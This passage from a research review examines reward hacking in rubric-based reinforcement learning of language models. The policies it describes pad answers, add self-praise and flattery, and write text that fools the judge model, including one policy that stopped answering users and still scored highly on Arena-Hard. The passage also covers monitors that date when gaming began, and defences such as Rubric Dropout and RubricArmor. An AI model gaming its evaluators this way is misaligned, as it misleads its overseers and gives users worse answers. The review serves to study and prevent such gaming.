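The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench's questions, where the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. Without seeing the rubric, the panel preferred the original model's answer on 57% of the 718 questions that had a clear winner under both methods. The trained model's answers to these questions were 1.7 times as long as the original's, compared with 2.8 times on the main test, so how much it pads its answers seems to depend on the question.

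### Rewarding what an answer contains

The rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 questions. Criteria for the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a clear style, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those for the absence of something, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6%. The next table shows how well the answers met each type before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B.

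| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a suitable style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

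Safety warnings increased the most, probably because a policy can add "consult a doctor" to almost any answer. But they account for only about 3 points of the 13.5-point rise in the total score. Specific facts account for about 6, so much of the gain came from information that the rubric's writer thought a good answer should contain.

The answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared different checkpoints' answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). The trained model's extra errors therefore seem to come from making more claims, not from a higher error rate per claim.

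These are correlations, and the study did not train a policy on rubrics that gave more weight to errors and padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the incentive directly by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them with medical rubrics from the same collection. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Adding useful but unrequested material raised it by 22.7 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Training on such scores would therefore reward a policy much more for adding material than for keeping the most important advice.

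In science, the criteria more often required a derivation. Merely naming an item earned nothing, but extra material still added 10.8 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the reversal to adding up points for separate criteria, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to missing penalties. The edits fit both explanations, because a large enough penalty for padding could also have cancelled the reward for extra material.

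### A taste for short answers?

Even when the panel did not see the rubric, it had instructions to score conciseness and to rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Its scale for factual correctness also counted errors instead of measuring their share of the claims, so an answer with one error in ten claims would get a 5, while one with three errors in thirty would get a 3.

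Telling the panel to count errors is reasonable in medicine, because each false statement can mislead a patient, but it makes it hard to tell whether the panel would have judged the longer answers worse without that instruction. Each training setting ran only once, and no human experts compared the trained model's answers with the original model's.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* partly answers these doubts. It reports training a four-billion-parameter model three times on medical rubrics and testing it against criteria written by physicians. The score on HealthBench's full rubrics, which reward coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On a smaller set of consensus criteria, which the paper uses to measure whether an answer is appropriate, the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps.

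DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied the criteria in both tests. Its verdicts agreed with physicians' almost as well as physicians agreed with one another. Under a second judge, from the same model family as the one used in training, the score on the consensus criteria fell less, from 78.0 to 69.8. Answers became less appropriate by both judges' scores, though the size of the decline differed.

Length alone does not seem to explain the fall. When the researchers halved the maximum length during training, answers became 42% shorter but scored only 27.1 on the consensus criteria. But they were still more than twice as long as the original model's answers, so the experiment doesn't rule out some harm from padding.

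The evidence from science is much less consistent. Two models compared answers from before and after training without seeing a rubric. Where each had a clear preference, GPT-5.6-luna chose the original model's answer 90.3% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it 1.2% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the padding but gave more weight to the extra coverage. When it checked for redundancy separately, it passed almost none of the trained model's answers, compared with more than a third of the original's.

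Whether training improved the science answers therefore depends on how much a reader values thoroughness over focus. A student preparing for an exam might prefer the longer answer, but a researcher checking one fact might not. On writing tasks the two models agreed, almost always choosing the trained policy's answers. The best evidence that rubric training made answers worse comes from medicine, and those results may not hold for every subject.

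### When the stronger judge is fooled too

These tests all treat a stronger model's verdict as the standard. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how that can fail. Its standard was GPT-OSS-120B, the better of Mahmoud and colleagues' two training judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's scores, then used those models as judges in training. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

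With judges that scored immediately, the policies eventually earned nearly perfect training scores while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B collapsed. Larger judges only delayed this. Liu and colleagues also gave a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each request. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect, but the policies still learned to game the judge.

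With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the scores from GPT-OSS-120B also rose, which would usually count as success. But when the researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that led the judge to approve. They rewrote GPT-OSS-120B's instructions several times but could not prevent this.

The trick also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, this policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, although it had started as Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. This shows that a respected judge can give useless answers a high score. Policies that started from two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark, so other policies may not find such a trick.

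Mahmoud and colleagues' panel is harder to fool because a trick would have to work on models from three developers. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so Liu and colleagues' result is little evidence of whether tricks carry over between developers. Liu and colleagues' policies also needed 700 to 1,000 steps before the scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose sharply, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' main medical run with GPT-4o-mini ended at step 475.

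How the training judge is related to the referee seems to matter too. The small reasoning judges were trained on GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues left out the reasoning, the policies got inflated scores from the training judge but not from GPT-OSS-120B. The risk should therefore be greatest when one model is both judge and referee, as DeepSeek-V3.2 was in EvoRubrics and GPT-4o-mini was in Gunjal and colleagues' medical comparison. Nobody has shown that the policies in those studies used such tricks, but a score from the same model could not rule it out. Having people read a sample of the answers would be an additional check that takes little effort, and it was how Liu and colleagues discovered the problem.

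## Attempts to prevent rubric gaming

The simplest way to stop a trick that developers have noticed is to write a criterion that penalises it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 rubrics for writing, conversation and other open-ended tasks. The model learned to flatter its readers and praise its own answers because the judge rewarded this. The team studied these answers and added "defense rubrics" that penalise such habits. The finished model scored an average of 5.2 points higher than the starting model across eight benchmarks, but the study doesn't separate the effect of the defense rubrics from that of the rest of the training. Kimi K2's rules against opening compliments and self-justification serve the same purpose as these rubrics.

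Other teams have had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues cite an instruction-following project in which policies wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge, and whose developers also proposed criteria against this. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), policies claimed that their answers were correct or met the rubric. The researchers regraded such answers and instructed the judge to quote supporting text and give no credit for a claim alone. This covers more than a ban on particular phrases would, because it applies to unsupported claims however they are worded.

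*AMARIS* (2026) automates the repair of gamed rubrics. During training, a language model looks for signs of gaming and revises one set of criteria, while a second set, the anchors, stays fixed. A cap on the total reward stops new criteria from inflating the scale. The model also records lessons for later revisions. One example in its instructions is that a criterion for wit invites sarcasm.

All these repairs respond to a habit that the policy already has, so they depend on someone noticing it in time.

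### Planting a bias to date the gaming

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when gaming begins, because nobody knows the true quality of each answer or all of the judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL that plants a known bias:

training score = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted trait, otherwise 0)

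One study trained Qwen3-4B on either instruction following or health questions. Each run rewarded one of four traits: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The study defined the start of gaming as the step at which the training score had diverged from the ordinary score and the trait had become common among high-scoring answers.

Six of the eight runs led to gaming. In the other two, the policy did not learn to add blessings to instruction-following responses or to use the fixed format in health responses, perhaps because these traits were too rare for it to discover. The last column of the next table gives the estimate of when gaming began from a detection agent, described below.

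| Planted trait | Task | Odds ratio | Start of gaming (step) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Blessing | Health | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |

The odds ratio compares how common the trait was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers contain self-praise (odds of 0.25) and 30% of poor ones do (odds of 0.43), the ratio is 0.58. A low ratio means rewarding good answers initially works against the trait, which would explain why self-praise took so long to spread. With only six runs, there could be other explanations, such as how common each trait was at the start.

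A pilot run of 300 steps would have revealed the favoured words and the blessings but missed the self-praise, so defence criteria written after a short pilot may leave out habits that appear late. Most traits spread quickly once gaming began, but the fixed format did not. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced that format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other traits.

Self-praise also harmed performance the most. Training on health questions without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The policies that learned the favoured words or the blessings still ended slightly above 42.8. Arena-Hard was a poor test for detecting the harm. The policy that learned self-praise in instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following test, but its Arena-Hard score barely changed,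 from 10.3 to 10.5.

The detection agent sees the requests, rubrics, answers and training scores but not the planted bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy is exploiting, and searches for the training step at which the exploitation became established. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of its error on the format run. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model it used. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the gaming in three of the six runs.

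Because all six runs contained gaming, this comparison tests how well the agent identifies when gaming began, but not how often it raises false alarms. The judge in each run also had only one planted bias, which gave a large bonus, whereas a real judge may have several weaker biases. If the agent's date is correct, developers could return to a checkpoint from before the gaming and add a criterion, but the agent doesn't write that criterion.

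### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* tries to prevent gaming without requiring anyone to identify how the model games the rubric. At each training step, it hides a random share of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three. It scores every answer in a group on the same remaining criteria so that the comparison stays fair.

Suppose an answer is 4 points ahead of its group's average. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, hiding each criterion with a probability of one half leaves a lead of either 4 or 0. If it comes from four criteria worth 1 point each, the lead varies less. In general, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, hiding a share f gives

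average lead = (1 − f) × full lead

variance of the lead = f × (1 − f) × sum of the squared leads on each criterion

Both answers keep an average lead of 2, but the variance is 4 when the lead comes from one criterion and 1 when it comes from four. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore produces a more erratic signal than a broad improvement. The paper presents this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The trick still leads on average, so by this reasoning dropout should slow its spread but not reverse it.

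The experiments used medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy on other benchmarks. The next table compares using the full rubric with hiding about half of its criteria.

| Policy and subject | Best score, full rubric | Best score, half hidden | Average over steps 400–600, full rubric | Average over steps 400–600, half hidden |
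|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |

The best scores are nearly the same with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slows the later decline. Even with dropout, the 8B science policy fell 16 points from its peak. Developers who can run regular checks with a stronger judge would gain more by stopping training near the peak. Dropout is more useful to those who can't, but hiding too many criteria can hurt performance. With about 60% of the criteria hidden, the 8B medical policy did slightly worse than with the full rubric.

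Every figure comes from a single run, except those for the 4B medical policy with half its criteria hidden, which was trained twice. Those two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the full rubric, so at least this gain from hiding criteria may be due to chance.

Dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria overlap, hiding each with probability one half hides all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together. It added another 0.8 to 2.8 points to the late averages. But the 2.8-point gain is measured against the weaker of the two 4B medical runs, and in an earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

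Neither version can make up for a quality that the rubric leaves out. For example, if no criterion penalises padding, no subset of the criteria will. Dropout would also do little if self-praise in a response makes the judge mark every criterion more generously, because the remaining criteria would be inflated too.

### When minor advice outweighs a serious fault

In the medical runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the policies' answers gained coverage on HealthBench but became less appropriate, which the paper attributes to adding up points. The sum can favour the worse answer. Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 39 °C, a fever that needs prompt medical assessment at that age.

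| Criterion | Points | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a doctor must see the baby at once | 3 | Urgency |
| Lists signs that call for an ambulance | 3 | Urgency |
| Says to keep offering feeds | 2 | Care until then |
| Recommends light clothing | 1 | Care until then |
| Explains how to recheck the temperature | 1 | Care until then |

The next table scores three answers in three ways.

| Answer | Points added up | Grouped | Grouped, with failure clause |
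|---|---|---|---|
| Meets only the two urgency criteria | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Meets everything except seeing a doctor | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Meets everything, but mentions the doctor after two pages on home care | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

When the points are added up, the answer that never mentions a doctor scores higher than the one that gives only the urgent advice. The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a medical protocol. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as one for delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points even if the answer meets all the criteria.

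Grouping criteria, so that a response earns points only if it meets all of them, reduces the reward for adding isolated details. In a group of three, if a policy meets each of the first two criteria half the time, independently, then meeting the third earns points only a quarter of the time.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times with each reward. The table gives average scores from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took no part in training.

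| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the scoring method matters. But giving one rating for the whole list, a method Gunjal and colleagues had already used in 2025, did as well as ProRubric. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, compared with at most 3.2 for the simpler changes.

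ProRubric only limited the damage. Its medical policy still ended 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. Points from different groups of criteria still add up, so extra material can still raise the reward, and the answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Larger groups would reduce this incentive but give the policy less to learn from. With all the criteria in one group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the answer groups.

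The best medical result came from a method that used no rubric reward. Fine-tuning the model to imitate sample answers distributed with the rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3. The fine-tuned model scored about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench's full rubrics, but its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 41.1% to 36.0%.

### One quality falls as the total rises

The total score can also rise while one part of the rubric declines. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, had GPT-5.4 sort the criteria in a set of chat rubrics into five qualities: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As they trained Qwen3-4B, the total kept rising but the style score stalled. After they removed the statistical overlap between the qualities, the remaining style and factual reliability scores both declined. Scores also fell on the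 conciseness criteria, which made up a third of the weight for style.

Xia and colleagues blame uneven weights, because the qualities that improved carried much more weight than those that stalled or got worse. Their first remedy is to compute a separate GRPO advantage for each quality and average them with equal weight. In the next example, content criteria carry 95% of the weight and conciseness carries 5%.

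| Answer | Content | Conciseness | Weighted total | Average of the two advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.64 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.53 | −0.38 |

Answer B drops from second place to last because it is the only one the judge marked as rambling. That is useful if the judge is right, but a mistaken verdict on this minor criterion would now count as much as all the differences in content.

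Xia and colleagues also trained policies with Rubric Dropout, so their study is one of the few that directly compare remedies. The table gives averages over steps 400–600.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | ResearchQA | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted total | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Dropout (better of 30% and 50%) | 69.5 | 81.8 | 45.0 | 55.5 |
| Separate advantages | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

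The results are independent evidence for dropout, but separate advantages worked better in chat and science. In medicine, where the weights were more even to begin with, the two methods worked about equally well.

Two of these tests provide little evidence about gaming. Arena-Hard barely detected the planted self-praise in CHERRL, and HealthBench's full rubrics reward coverage, which can rise while appropriateness falls. GPQA-Diamond is more reassuring because it has an answer key. The 9-point gain over the ordinary total is about 18 of its 198 questions. Answers from the model trained with separate advantages were also 13% shorter at step 600, although they had grown by more than a third since step 400.

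The second remedy addresses qualities that no criterion mentions. It adds the part of a preference-trained reward model's score that the rubric scores don't predict. This part also includes the reward model's biases, such as any tendency to score long answers higher. The remedy averaged 79.6 on Arena-Hard, its only test. The reward model alone reached 77.1, well above every method that used only rubrics, so most of the gain came from the reward model. In EvoLM's experiments, however, a Skywork reward model produced the worst policy, so adding a reward model is not a dependable fix.

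### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for loopholes in a rubric before the policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one language model write an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. In the paper's example, the request is for the capital of France, and the answer names Paris but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks.

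A separate judge then decides whether the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality. If so, another model revises the rubric. The system, RubricArmor, accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are preserved, a test that MPO lacks. RubricArmor repeats the process for up to seven rounds, stopping early if the rubric no longer changes.

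Yang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics gave the higher score to the better of two answers. Across nine test sets, accuracy averaged 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the request, 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%. Rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain did not come from a longer list.

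The benefit was smaller in training. The next table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval for three policies, each trained with rubrics for 2,000 requests.

| Policy | Before training | Rubrics straight from the request | Best other method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

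RubricArmor leads each time, but by less than 0.3 points with the strongest policy. Yang and colleagues treat its lead in length-adjusted scores as indirect evidence of less gaming. A more direct test would have a stronger judge regrade the trained policies' answers and count the undeserved credit, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

The repairs may also be too narrow. A criterion that checks the continent catches the answer that puts Paris in Asia, but not one that gets the city's population wrong. The attacker can find only the tricks that a language model comes up with when looking for them, whereas a policy in training tries many thousands of answers and learns to repeat whatever earns points.

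### Can these methods replace co-evolution?

Co-evolution is meant to produce criteria that still separate better answers from worse ones as the policy improves, and to add penalties for habits that appear during training. The next table shows how far the simpler methods can penalise something that the original rubric leaves out, and their drawbacks.

| Method | Can it penalise what the rubric leaves out? | Extra cost |
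|---|---|---|
| Defence criteria | Yes, once someone has noticed the habit | Studying answers and writing criteria |
| Rubric Dropout | No | Almost none |
| ProRubric | Only what its failure clauses name | One round of rubric writing; effect on judging cost not measured |
| Separate advantages | No | Sorting the criteria once |
| Added reward model | Yes, if the reward model values it | Running a second model during training |
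| RubricArmor | Yes, if the attacker finds the defect | Up to seven rounds of model calls per request |

Of these methods, only defence criteria respond to what the policy does during training. Dropout is particularly weak against saturation, because any subset of a saturated rubric is also saturated. Late in training, the 8B medical policies in the dropout experiments earned about 98% of the available points, with or without hidden criteria, while scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were already below their peak. At that stage, only new criteria or another source of reward could guide the policy.

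The simpler methods do expose weaknesses in co-evolution. A system that keeps writing new criteria but still adds up their points gives the model an incentive to accept serious faults in exchange for points from minor advice. Favouring criteria on which answers score differently may also be risky. *Rubric Dropout* reports a run that gave such criteria more weight, and its average score in medicine late in training was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the unmodified rubric. This was one run with a simplified version of the method, but the result may be relevant to DR Tulu, which also keeps the added criteria whose scores vary most.

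Part of the benefit of co-evolution may come from varying the rubrics. In EvoRubrics, a rubric writer that produced several new rubrics for each question beat fixed expert rubrics even without being trained. Hiding random criteria also varies what the policy has to satisfy and takes less compute. Comparing the two methods would show how much the new wording adds.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is between RubricArmor and Rubric-ARM, which trains its rubric writer and judge alternately. Rubric-ARM's rubrics averaged 68.5% on the nine preference tests, compared with 77.1% for RubricArmor's. But Rubric-ARM's writer has only 8 billion parameters, whereas RubricArmor used Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The comparison also used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge instead of the one trained alongside Rubric-ARM's writer. It tested only the rubrics and did not train a policy on those from Rubric-ARM.

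The main policy experiments on dropout, ProRubric, separate advantages and RubricArmor likewise do not include rubrics that change with the policy. The two approaches can be combined, as in *MetaRubric*, which revises criteria in response to the policy's errors and bases part of the credit on whether an answer's content is supported. A fair test would train the same policy on a grouped rubric with dropout and, separately, on a co-evolving rubric, using the same judge and computing budget. Physicians would then compare the answers without seeing either rubric.
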